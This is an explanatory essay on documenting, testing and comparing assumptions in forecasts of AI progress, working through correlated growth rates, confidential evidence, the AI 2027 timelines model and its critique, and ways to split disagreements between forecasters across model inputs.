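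The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), the British government's guidance on checking analysis, is better for catching assumptions that nobody owns or that have gone out of date. Its assumptions log should describe each assumption, quantify its effect and reliability, and record who made it, when and why, and who signed it off. In the book, "should" means that analysts comply or explain why they haven't. The rule that a different person must check the work has no such exception. The book also suggests a "sunset date" after which nobody should use the analysis without a review, and the expiry date in the record above copies that idea.

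A separate decisions log covers choices that aren't numbers. Epoch's decision to exclude two AlphaGo programs would belong there, since it changed the measured growth of frontier compute from 3.3x to 4.2x per year.

The AQuA log has no specific entry for an observation window, a projection period or a correlation, and signing off an assumption doesn't guarantee that it is correct. The AQuA Book describes an error in the Department for Education's school funding allocations for 2024–25 that the department's quality assurance failed to detect.

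Neither approach does much to distinguish a careful study from a hunch. Muehlhauser (2017) addressed this in the "reasoning transparency" standard, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Under this standard, authors should open with their main conclusions, identify the considerations that matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. Muehlhauser lists many kinds of support, from carefully examining studies the author feels qualified to assess down to a vague impression from reading and conversations. In the worked record, the support for the correlation of 0.5 is close to the bottom of that list, and the forecaster should say so.

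One of Muehlhauser's examples also shows how to record a revision. David Roodman raised an estimate of the chance of an extreme solar storm from 0.33% to 0.70% per decade and widened the 95% interval from 0–4.0% to 0–11.6%. Roodman gave both versions, so readers could see that the central estimate had doubled and the uncertainty had grown even more. But the standard has no fixed fields or independent checker, so an honest author who never thought about correlation would leave it out.

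### Testing one rate, then several together

Suppose the forecaster wants to know when effective compute will reach 10,000 times its starting level. Training compute grows 3.5x per year, with an 80% interval of 2.5x to 5x taken from the record. Algorithmic progress is 4x per year, with an assumed 80% interval of 2x to 8x. Together, these rates give a central forecast of 3.5 years.

The first step is to vary one rate while holding the other at its central value. Moving algorithmic progress from 2x to 8x changes the answer from 4.7 years to 2.8, while moving compute growth from 2.5x to 5x changes it from 4.0 years to 3.1. Algorithmic progress has about twice the effect, so it deserves the longer defence. But if both rates are at the bottom of their intervals, the answer is 5.7 years, which neither test would show.

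To vary them together, let c and a be the half-widths of the two intervals in natural logarithms. If both logarithms follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the half-width for their product is

√(c² + a² + 2ρca)

Here c is 0.35 and a is 0.69. Treating the rates as independent sets ρ to zero, which removes the last term. A slow year for compute is then as likely to coincide with fast algorithmic progress as with slow progress, so the errors partly cancel.

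| Correlation | Growth in effective compute per year, 80% interval | Increase after four years | Years to 10,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5x to 31x | 1,800x to 890,000x | 2.7 to 4.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.7x to 35x | 1,000x to 1,600,000x | 2.6 to 5.3 |
| 1 | 5x to 40x | 625x to 2,560,000x | 2.5 to 5.7 |

After four years, the top of the range is about 500 times the bottom if the rates are independent and about 1,500 times if the correlation is 0.5. The error from wrongly assuming independence grows with the number of rates. With four equally uncertain rates, assuming independence makes the range half as wide, on a logarithmic scale, as it would be if all four moved together.

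Simulation is easier for a larger model. The forecaster draws two independent standard normal numbers, z₁ and z₂, uses z₁ for compute growth and ρz₁ + √(1 − ρ²)z₂ for algorithmic progress, scales each to its own interval, runs the model, and repeats the process several thousand times. The 10th and 90th percentiles of the results give the 80% interval. Epoch AI used a similar method to estimate when training time would stop growing. It sampled both the trend and the longest useful run, then calculated when they met. Its conservative and aggressive scenarios for counting models above a threshold instead move three inputs together to their low or high values, which treats the inputs as perfectly correlated.

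Correlation between compute growth and algorithmic progress can narrow the range as well as widen it. Researchers who overstate past compute growth by 20%, for example, understate algorithmic progress by about 17%, so the product of the two stays right. These errors are negatively correlated, so assuming independence would make the range too wide. Future changes in the two are probably positively correlated, because a shortage of chips would slow both training runs and experiments. A forecaster should record the two correlations separately.

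### Common failures

The interval around a fitted growth rate covers only uncertainty about the past trend, though people often present it as an interval for the future. Epoch's 4x to 6x a year, for example, compounds to 256x to 1,296x over four years. The range is wider if growth also varies from year to year. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms, a typical year falls between 3.4x and 7.5x. With five past yearly changes, Farmer and Lafond's formula then gives a 90% range of about 107x to 3,650x over the same four years. The 80% interval for projected growth in the record above has the width this formula gives, but the 0.4 is a judgement. Even the wider range assumes that the average growth rate stays the same.

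A mixed window averages two periods with different rates. A single trend line through the ten largest language models from June 2017 to May 2024 gives growth of 10x per year, against 5.0x per year since mid-2020. Epoch's model with a break in the trend fitted better than the single line in 98% of bootstrap samples. After four years, projections at the two rates differ by a factor of about sixteen. Multiplying rates from different periods causes a similar problem. Multiplying compute growth of 5x per year from 2020 to 2025 by algorithmic progress of about 3x per year from 2012 to 2023 gives 15x per year, but effective compute may never have grown at that rate in any period.

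People also drop definitions when they copy figures. In December 2025, Epoch's dashboard gave the pace of the ECI as 15.5 points per year, and in November 2026 it gave 14. Someone who copied only the numbers might conclude that progress had slowed. But the first figure covers the period since the start of 2024, and the second covers the period since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, so comparing them can't show that progress slowed.

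The code and the text may also not match. In a small example, Epoch's headline gives 4.4x per year while the table below it gives 4.7x. The AI 2027 forecast also had a mismatch. The safest remedy is to have the program insert its results directly into the text. The independent checker should then rerun the code on the saved data and try an artificial case with a known answer. If each year's compute is four times the previous year's, the program should return 4.0x.

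### When the evidence is confidential

Sometimes the best evidence for a rate is inside a company, as with METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. According to a German version of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

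A forecaster who uses such a rate should record who saw the evidence and when, what kind of evidence it was, who could remove material, and whether the removed material mattered to the conclusion. Other METR reports offer wording to follow. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* opens by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers list non-public material, such as a draft internal review and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and try to mark each conclusion it influenced. An appendix explains how the updated review differs from the original.

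The record should also disclose the reviewer's ties to the company. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations but receives access and free use of models from the companies it works with.

The forecaster should give the best rate that published figures support next to the confidential rate. For Anthropic's acceleration, that is 1.7 times, from the company's document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports this figure alongside METR's 1.9. If the old pace was 15 ECI points per year, using one figure instead of the other changes the date of a 30-point gain by only about six weeks.

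The confidential data matter far more to the explanation for the pace than to the pace itself. Infobae also reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. A forecast that AI will keep speeding up research depends on that share, but outsiders cannot check it because of the redactions. Forecasters should therefore list the pace and its cause separately and rate the reliability of each.

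The published alternative may be biased. KSL reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration". When a reviewer gives the direction of a bias but not its size, the forecaster can adjust the estimate to correct for it, but should record the change as a judgement.

Somebody should be accountable for keeping a source confidential, even when confidentiality may be justified. Under the AQuA Book, a British department may leave an important model off its public list for reasons such as national security or commercial interests, if it documents the reason internally and its director of analysis agrees. A forecaster who withholds a source can follow the same rule and name the disclosure that would trigger a revision. Anthropic disclosed Claude's training compute in December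 2026, when McCandlish decided that the question had become important enough to accept the competitive disadvantage. Forecasters who had listed that disclosure as a trigger would have known immediately which of their estimates to reopen.

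## Challenging and defending a growth assumption: the AI 2027 case

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. The group published a quantitative model with the scenario to show why that date was plausible. In June a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the model's equations, inputs and code. The group replied publicly, accepted some objections and rejected others, and calculated how much the main corrections changed its forecast.

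### The model

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 copies of this system for each of its research engineers. Each copy would do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

Their first method extends the trend in METR's 80% time horizons. The two forecasters mostly share inputs:

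| Input | Central value | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None |
| Horizon required (Lifland) | 10 years of work | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Horizon required (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months of work | 16 hours to 4,000 hours |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Change per doubling, if superexponential | 10% less time | None |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |

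The 4.5-month doubling time is a compromise. METR's data gave about 7 months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024, and a separate coding benchmark gave 2.5 months. Lifland assigned a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to a shrinking one and 10% to a lengthening one. Jurkovic assigned 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively.

These inputs give the number of months the required progress would take at the 2024 pace. The model then shortens that time to account for AI's increasing help with research. It treats algorithms as half of all progress and multiplies their pace by about 1.1 at the start, rising to 8.5 in Lifland's version when the superhuman coder arrives.

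The second method, benchmarks-and-gaps, estimates when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks built by METR. It then adds the time needed to close seven remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to 42.5 months, and those of forecasters at the company FutureSearch add up to 74.6 months.

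Lifland's inputs gave a median date of August 2027 under the first method and December 2028 under the second, which Lifland trusted more. FutureSearch's median was 2032. Its *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* endorses the second method, so the later date comes from different inputs, not a different structure.

### Infinitely many doublings in 45 months

Suppose the first doubling takes D months and each later one takes 10% less time. Then n doublings take

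D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10D × (1 − 0.9^n)

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10D. With D at 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit within 45 months. Solving for n gives the horizon H after t months from a starting horizon H₀:

H = H₀ / (1 − t/10D)^6.58

The exponent is ln 2 divided by −ln 0.9. At t = 10D the denominator is zero and the horizon is infinite, whatever H₀ is. More generally, if each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite at t = D/α.

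The starting horizon therefore has very little effect on the date. The table gives the time needed to reach Lifland's target of 10 work-years (20,000 hours), before any speedup from AI research:

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 6.1 years | 3.1 years |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 8.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 15 milliseconds | 32.2 | 12.1 years | 3.6 years |
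| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 19.5 years | 3.7 years |

Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the date by 13 years if the doubling time is constant, but by only eight months if it shrinks, as in the superexponential case. The target also matters little in the superexponential case, because growth is extremely fast near the end, and going from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 takes about five weeks. Jurkovic's target is about 80 times lower than Lifland's, yet it brings the superexponential date forward by less than eight months, compared with more than two years in the constant case.

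Only two inputs matter, D and α. The time to reach any point on the curve is proportional to D. Reaching Lifland's target takes 37 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 51 months if it takes 5% less, and 28 months if it takes 15% less.

titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, derived the infinity and reported a test by a Reddit user who started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds. The median moved to 2035, because runs with a constant doubling time responded to the change, but the most likely date stayed in mid-2026. thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, mostly defended the model but agreed that this result exposed a fault. thezvi argued that the superexponential effect shouldn't begin until the horizon is at least minutes long.

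The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On this view, the ease of each doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a weaker AI starts further back on the same curve. At 15 nanoseconds, the doubling time would be about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take roughly 160 years. This removes the absurd result, but nobody can then safely update the starting horizon alone. This argument also doesn't support the 10% figure.

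### Reasons for the curve

titotal examined four arguments for superexponential growth in the original write-up and found none of them convincing. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal showed that this points the other way. If an early model waited seven months for release and a recent one waited a single month, developers finished them further apart than the release dates suggest, so progress was slower than it looked. thezvi agreed, and Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew the argument.

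The faster doubling METR has measured since 2024 was another argument for a growth rate that keeps rising. A move to a new constant rate would explain the data equally well, as would a temporary boost from training models to act as agents. The AI Futures Project later accepted that the recent speedup was weak evidence and relied on two theoretical arguments instead.

The first argument is that a superintelligence would have an infinite time horizon, measured in human working time, because it would beat human coders at tasks of every length. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so if such a system is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, growth must become faster than exponential at some point. The original write-up had mentioned this argument without fully endorsing it.

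*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* objects that this argument partly begs the question. If superintelligence requires superexponential growth, that could equally be a reason to doubt that the current trajectory leads there. Even if superintelligence is coming, the argument doesn't show when growth departs from the exponential, and the forecast depends on whether that happens early. The AI Futures Project concedes that growth could stay nearly exponential until close to the end, but considers this unlikely.

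The second argument is that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, while short ones depend more on specialized knowledge. Progress in general skills helps with many long tasks at once, so later doublings should be easier. titotal doubted this for language models, because far more examples and tutorials exist for short tasks than for year-long projects. thezvi found it plausible, since an AI that can recover from its errors for a year has solved most of what makes a two-year task difficult.

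Lifland tried to put numbers on this intuition without looking at what they implied for the curve. He compared the step from 1 to 4 hours with the step from 1 to 4 weeks, which implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last. Comparing 1 to 4 weeks with 1 to 4 years implied 30%. By these estimates, the model's 10% is too high for short tasks and too low for long ones. The estimates are one person's impressions, but they show that a forecaster can believe in the effect without believing it is a constant 10%.

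### Inputs treated as certain

The starting horizon and the 10% were fixed values in the model, although METR's graph showed error bars and the 10% was among the model's most influential numbers. thezvi agreed that most of the inputs should have been uncertain, and added that including uncertainty allows for earlier dates as well as later ones.

Lifland added uncertainty to the 10% in an update dated May 2025, before titotal published. This moved the median date by only a month because values above and below 10% largely cancel out, though they widen the range. The AI Futures Project refused to add uncertainty to the starting horizon because it expected little effect. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks is often a factor of two in either direction. An error of one doubling moves the date by 4.5 months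 if the doubling time is constant and by less than one month on the superexponential curve, before accounting for research speedups. The refusal was reasonable for an error of that size, but a single fixed value still makes the forecast look more precise than it is.

thezvi was more worried about the targets. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed by a factor of about 80 on the horizon that a superhuman coder needs in the first method, yet gave identical intervals for the horizon milestone in the second. Part of the explanation is that Lifland's 10 years includes an allowance for differences between METR's tasks and real work, which the second method handles through separate gaps. A reader comparing the two forecasters would need that explanation beside the numbers.

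### A bad hindcast and a bug

titotal ran the model backwards and found that it disagreed with the authors' own beliefs about the past. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

titotal blamed an unjustified equation, but the AI Futures Project traced the problem to a coding error. Let x be the fraction of the required progress already complete. The code multiplied the pace of algorithmic research by

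1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^x

and Lifland had intended

1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^x

Both formulas start at 1.1 and end at 8.5. Halfway through, the first gives 3.06 and the second 1.87. For dates before the start, x is negative and the first formula falls below 1, which would mean that early AI tools made researchers slower.

The overall pace is the average of this multiplier and 1, because AI assistance doesn't speed up the growth of compute. If a superhuman coder needs 60 months of progress at the 2024 pace, roughly the model's median, it arrives after about 31 months with the first formula and 39 with the second. The full simulation gave an error of nine months.

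titotal's other hindcast concerned the time horizons themselves, where the superexponential curve fitted past models badly. Fixing the bug made that fit much better and the fit of the constant curve worse. A rough calculation gives the same result. titotal puts GPT-3, released in May 2020, at two seconds, or 8.8 doublings below 15 minutes. Without any research speedup, the superexponential curve passes two seconds in mid-2019 and the constant 4.5-month curve does so in late 2021, so the superexponential curve comes closer.

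The AI Futures Project admitted that the good fit was largely luck, since nobody had tested it before publication. It also argued that hindcasts should count for less when there are few data points and they come from three benchmarks with different properties. That is a fair reason not to choose a curve by its fit to GPT-3, but the test was still worth running because it would have exposed the bug before release.

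### Differences between the code, the text and the graph

In the write-up, the second method fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores to predict when AI would match the best humans, but titotal found that the simulation never used the result. Each forecaster had supplied a separate range of dates, "informed by" the curve, and the peak of Jurkovic's range was well before the 80% interval from the fit. The AI Futures Project defended adjusting a fit by judgement but agreed that the text should have been clearer. It also accepted that the RE-Bench step had little point and dropped it from the next version.

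titotal made a mistake here too. The critique first accused the authors of leaving these dates out of the write-up, but they were in one of its tables. titotal corrected the claim and apologized.

The best-known graph had worse problems, because no run of the model had produced its curve. Each doubling on the curve was supposed to take 15% less time than the one before, but the model used 10%. The group later discovered that the plotting code had applied the 15% to doublings of the logarithm of the horizon rather than the horizon itself. By then, members of the group had compared new AI models with this curve and described the match as support for their forecast.

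The AI Futures Project apologized but pointed out that the curve was higher in 2025 than the model's typical path, so the comparison had understated how well the new results supported short timelines. Even if that is right, new results that match a curve drawn separately from the model can't validate the model. Correcting the graph changed none of the forecast dates, because they didn't depend on it.

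Two smaller mismatches could also mislead a reader. The runs labeled "exponential" became superexponential once the research speedup applied, and the authors have since added a qualifier. titotal suspected that the code started each simulation on the day someone ran it. If so, rerunning the same forecast later would push back every predicted date, even without new evidence.

### Other curves that fit

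With only 11 data points from METR, many curves are possible. titotal drew six and endorsed none of them:

| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's target | Reaches Lifland's target |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant growth at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
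| METR's constant long-term trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | Never | Never |

titotal also fitted the superexponential curve directly to the data, with no research speedup. It matched the past almost exactly as well as the gradual acceleration in the table, which has the same number of adjustable parameters. By 2030 the first predicts an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

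The AI Futures Project agreed with this part of the critique and said it would have suited the project's own blog. thezvi replied that forecasters know many curves fit and choose among them using much more than METR's data. This is legitimate, but the support for the chosen curve then comes from the theory rather than the fit.

More data have not settled the matter. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 reanalysis, found that four growth curves fit the data equally well. Its 95% interval for the date when horizons reach 125 years is June 2031 to October 2033 with constant exponential growth, and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic curve. It also estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high, a far larger error than the factor of two above. A starting value ten times lower would delay the constant-doubling case by 15 months, before accounting for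 research speedups, but the superexponential case by only two or three months.

Curve fits are also easy to get wrong. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* proposed another curve that reaches infinity in finite time. A reader found a large error in the calculation, and the author conceded that the claim had no experimental support so far.

### Whether to publish an imperfect model

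titotal's broadest complaint was that people were making life decisions on the basis of a weak model with a sophisticated appearance. Physicists, titotal wrote, expect a model to have a strong conceptual basis or to match existing data before anyone acts on it. titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty.

The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid making assumptions about dates. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, assumes something about the next few decades of AI even if they refuse to give a probability. The group also argued that plans for extreme uncertainty have to cover an early arrival, that an explicit model is better than intuition alone, and that publishing one lets other people improve it. It paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each under a bounty it had offered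 for criticism.

The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that forecasts of AI catastrophe need formal peer review. thezvi, who quotes Cowen, replied that titotal's critique was peer review, and that it had worked. The nine-month bug supports thezvi's view, since outsiders could not have found its symptoms without public code. But a public critique can't undo the impression a forecast has already made. The write-up did not include an explicit warning about its reliance on intuitive judgement until December 2025, eight months after release.

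Other critics doubted the method of listing gaps. *Comments on AI 2027* argues that forecasters have tended to discover new gaps whenever AI closes the old ones. One of the forecast's authors accepted the warning in a reply there, but thought earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from superhuman coding. Lifland's forecast allows a median of 5.5 months for unknown gaps and FutureSearch's allows 14.7 months, both with little evidence.

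### Which objections changed the number

The effects below are for the time-horizon method with Lifland's inputs. Lifland credits Johnson with suggesting or inspiring the May changes.

| Objection | Response | Effect on the median |
|---|---|---|
| Research has diminishing returns | Changed in May 2025 | 13 months later |
| The research speedup hindcasts badly | Bug admitted | 9 months later |
| Superexponential growth should be able to start later | Changed in May 2025 | 5 months later |
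| The 10% has no uncertainty | Changed in May 2025 | 1 month later |
| The starting horizon has no uncertainty | Refused | Probably small |
| The release-gap argument points the wrong way | Argument withdrawn | None |
| The graph doesn't come from the model | Apology and new graph | None |
| Superexponential growth has too much weight | Refused | Potentially years |

Together, the corrections moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The AI Futures Project stressed that 30% is still substantial, and thezvi concluded that the criticisms changed only "the price" and left the basic findings intact. Both responses are fair as defenses of the claim that 2027 was plausible. But a delay of more than two years is a serious correction for anyone who had used the median, and most of it came from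 how the model represented AI-assisted research rather than from the curve that drew most of the attention.

The objections to the graph and to the unused RE-Bench fit did not change the forecast date, but they rightly lowered confidence in the authors' care, because a reader who finds one mismatch between code and text has reason to expect others.

The weight given to superexponential growth remains a matter of judgement, and it affects the forecast more than the bug does. With the bug fixed and central inputs, reaching Lifland's target takes about 27 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and about 50 months if the doubling time stays constant. titotal saw no justification for giving the superexponential curve a 40% weight, while the AI Futures Project decided after further thought that its 45% weight had been too low. The same choice dominates the project's successor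 model of December 2025. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* reports that switching that model to a constant doubling time moves its default date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045.

### Questions for a critic and answers for a defender

Critics should spend the most effort on inputs that affect the result. thezvi's rule is that modellers have to justify a choice only if it changes the outcome, and a quick test can show whether it does. Critics should also publish their own code and let the authors check the critique for factual errors, as titotal did.

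| A critic should ask | A defender should have ready |
|---|---|
| Which two or three inputs move the date most? | The date with each input at the low and high end of its range |
| What happens with an absurd input, such as a horizon of 15 nanoseconds? | The range in which the equation is valid, and which inputs must change together |
| Does the curve reach infinity, and when? | The date of the infinity, and the result with a curve that has none |
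| Why this curve and this rate of acceleration? | A reason that predicts when the acceleration starts and how strong it is |
| Does the model reproduce the past, including its hidden variables? | Hindcasts made before publication, with a reason for any data left out |
| Do two parts of the model use the same evidence of a speedup? | A run with each source of acceleration switched off in turn |
| Did the published code produce every number and graph? | A script that regenerates them from a fixed start date |
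| Where did judgement replace a fitted value? | Both values, the reason for the change and the name of the person who made it |
| Is the headline date the most likely year or the median? | Both, with the probability of arrival by several dates |
| What would the critic's preferred assumption give? | A version of the model that lets the critic enter it |

The distributions have long tails towards later dates, so the median is later than the most likely year. The May update moved the time-horizon method's most likely year from 2026 to 2027, while the updated median was February 2029. When AI 2027 came out, Lifland's overall median, which also allowed for factors outside the model, was 2030. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to its website explaining that 2027 had been its most likely year and that its medians were later.

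## Agreeing on a model's structure while disagreeing about speed

titotal and the AI Futures Project argued about equations, inputs and code all at once, which made it hard to tell how much each contributed to their disagreement. People who accept the same equations can find out. They write down one shared model, leave the growth rates and other doubtful numbers open, let each party enter its own values, and measure how much of the gap between the resulting dates each input causes.

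Forecasters first need to agree on what the date refers to. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. That 69-year difference would outweigh most disagreements about growth rates.

### One equation, two sets of inputs

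Suppose forecasters A and B agree that a milestone arrives once effective compute has grown by a factor of R, so that

T = ln R / ln(compute growth × algorithmic growth)

A thinks the milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and expects training compute to grow 4x per year and algorithms to improve 3x. B thinks it needs a million times today's level, and expects 2.5x and 2x. Effective compute then grows 12x per year for A and 5x for B, so A's forecast is 3.7 years and B's is 8.6. Mixing their inputs gives two more forecasts:

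| Years to the milestone | A's speed (12x) | B's speed (5x) |
|---|---|---|
| A's requirement (10^4) | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| B's requirement (10^6) | 5.6 | 8.6 |

Switching A's forecast to B's speed adds 2.0 years, and then switching to B's requirement adds another 2.9. If the requirement is switched first, it adds 1.9 years and the speed then adds 3.0. The order matters because each further tenfold increase takes 11 months at A's speed and 17 months at B's. Neither order is more correct, so the usual solution is to average them, which attributes about 2.5 years of the gap to speed and 2.4 to the requirement. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

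Splitting speed into compute growth and algorithmic progress gives three inputs and six possible orders. Compute growth then accounts for 1.4 years, algorithmic progress for 1.2 and the requirement for 2.3. The requirement's share has shrunk slightly although nobody changed their estimates, so the parties should decide how to group the inputs before they calculate the shares.

Because the equation is so simple, they could also compare ratios, which don't depend on the order. B's milestone is 2.3 times as far away as A's because the requirement contributes a factor of 1.50 and speed a factor of 1.54. Larger models rarely split into separate factors like this.

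Speed and the requirement account for nearly equal shares of the gap between the two forecasts, but speed is much easier to test. After two years, effective compute will have grown 144-fold if A is right and 25-fold if B is right, while nobody can observe the requirement until the milestone arrives. If the evidence supports A's speed, B's forecast falls to 5.6 years and the gap shrinks by 62%. If it supports B's speed, A's forecast rises to 5.7 years and the gap shrinks by 41%.

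### Models with editable inputs

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) and Epoch AI's GATE (2025) are much larger versions of this equation. According to the AI Futures Project, both use comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much effective compute AGI needs. They divide AI research into many tasks and estimate how much more effective compute it takes to automate all of them than to automate 20%. Both allow for the feedback from AI-assisted research. GATE also includes the wider economy, where automation raises output and some of that output pays for more chips and research.

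With Davidson's original settings, the Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and updating those rates alone gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, roughly a decade earlier. GATE's median inputs give 2034, but Epoch AI (2026) says the model still needs to be calibrated with real-world data, so the date is better treated as an illustration than as Epoch's forecast.

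The AI Futures Model of December 2025 replaces the brain comparison with METR's time horizons. A user chooses the horizon at which AI could automate all of a project's coding, and the model extends the trend to find the effective compute needed to reach it. The automated share of coding rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. Faster coding allows more experiments, and a separate variable, research taste, represents how well the AI chooses and interprets them. The website has sliders for the five most influential inputs and checkboxes that turn features off. The AI Futures Project invites readers to change the model's values, many of which it calls intuitive guesses.

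Editable inputs let people settle small disputes by experiment. In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a reader noticed that an input about time horizons also affected a later part of the forecast. Making each doubling of the horizon harder lengthened the period between automated coding and superintelligence from 2.7 years to more than four. A member of the team suspected that this period was longer only because it started later, when compute grows more slowly. To test this, the team member delayed its start by lengthening the current doubling time instead. The two runs reached automated coding in January 2040 and December 2039, and both reached superintelligence four years and two months later. This supported the explanation, although the team member added that the slope of the automation curve might also contribute.

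### Two authors, two dates

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, entered different values into the same model and then adjusted the results for things it leaves out.

| Median date for automated coding | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| From the model | Late 2030 | 2029 |
| After adjustment | Mid-2032 | 2030 |

Lifland added about a year and a half, mainly for unknown mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. Kokotajlo added a year, after weighing a strong intuition that automated coding is less than five years away against a wish to err on the side of caution. These adjustments widened the gap between their forecasts by about half a year. Swapping inputs cannot explain that half year, because the adjustments lie outside the model's equations. People comparing forecasts should therefore report their dates both before and after such adjustments,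 as these two did.

The difference is small compared with their uncertainty. Lifland's adjusted 80% interval runs from mid-2027 to 2085, and Kokotajlo's median is well inside it.

Kokotajlo also tested the shape of the curve by holding the doubling time constant. With the other inputs unchanged, this moves automated coding from 2029 to 2034. If the constant doubling time is about four months, the recent pace, automated coding arrives in 2030. But Kokotajlo doubted that the other inputs should stay the same, because someone who assumes a constant doubling time interprets very long horizons differently and might need a different target. Swapping inputs one at a time can create combinations that neither party believes, so inputs that depend on each other should be changed together.

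The team used similar accounting to explain its own change of mind since AI 2027. With central inputs and superexponential growth, the old model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one gives December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes the five years to these changes:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
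| Less benefit from AI-assisted research before full automation | 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute becomes an input | 1 year |

About two of the five years come from new rates and starting values, and about three from changes in how the model represents research. The team learned more from revising its equations than from the data that arrived in 2025. Two parties who accepted the old equations and argued only about rates would have missed most of this correction.

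### When fewer parameters help

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, which makes it hard for an outsider to know what they are agreeing to. Thomas Kwa built an alternative with eight in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It has two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / (C × S))^v)

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating 50% of tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining task, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. The exponents α and ζ determine how much it helps to add labour and compute, and β determines how quickly further progress gets harder. E₅₀ is the effective compute at which AI automates half the tasks, and v controls how quickly automation rises with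 effective compute.

Here, v determines the requirement R from the earlier example. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. Kwa starts with compute growing 2.6x per year and software improving 5x per year, which together make effective compute grow 13x per year. If that rate stayed constant, with no feedback from automation or slowdown in compute, reaching the low and high ends of the range would take 2.7 and 7.5 years.

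In the full simulation, the median date for 99% automation is 2032. Only β and v affect it much. Changing labour's importance relative to compute makes little difference because both grow quickly. Two people using this model would therefore know to argue about how much harder research becomes (β) and how readily better AI turns into automated work (v). They could also calculate exactly how much each input contributes to their disagreement by running the model once for every combination of their input values. That takes 256 runs with eight inputs. The larger model has 33 inputs and would need 8.6 billion runs, so its users have to randomly sample the orders in which inputs can be switched from one person's values to the other's.

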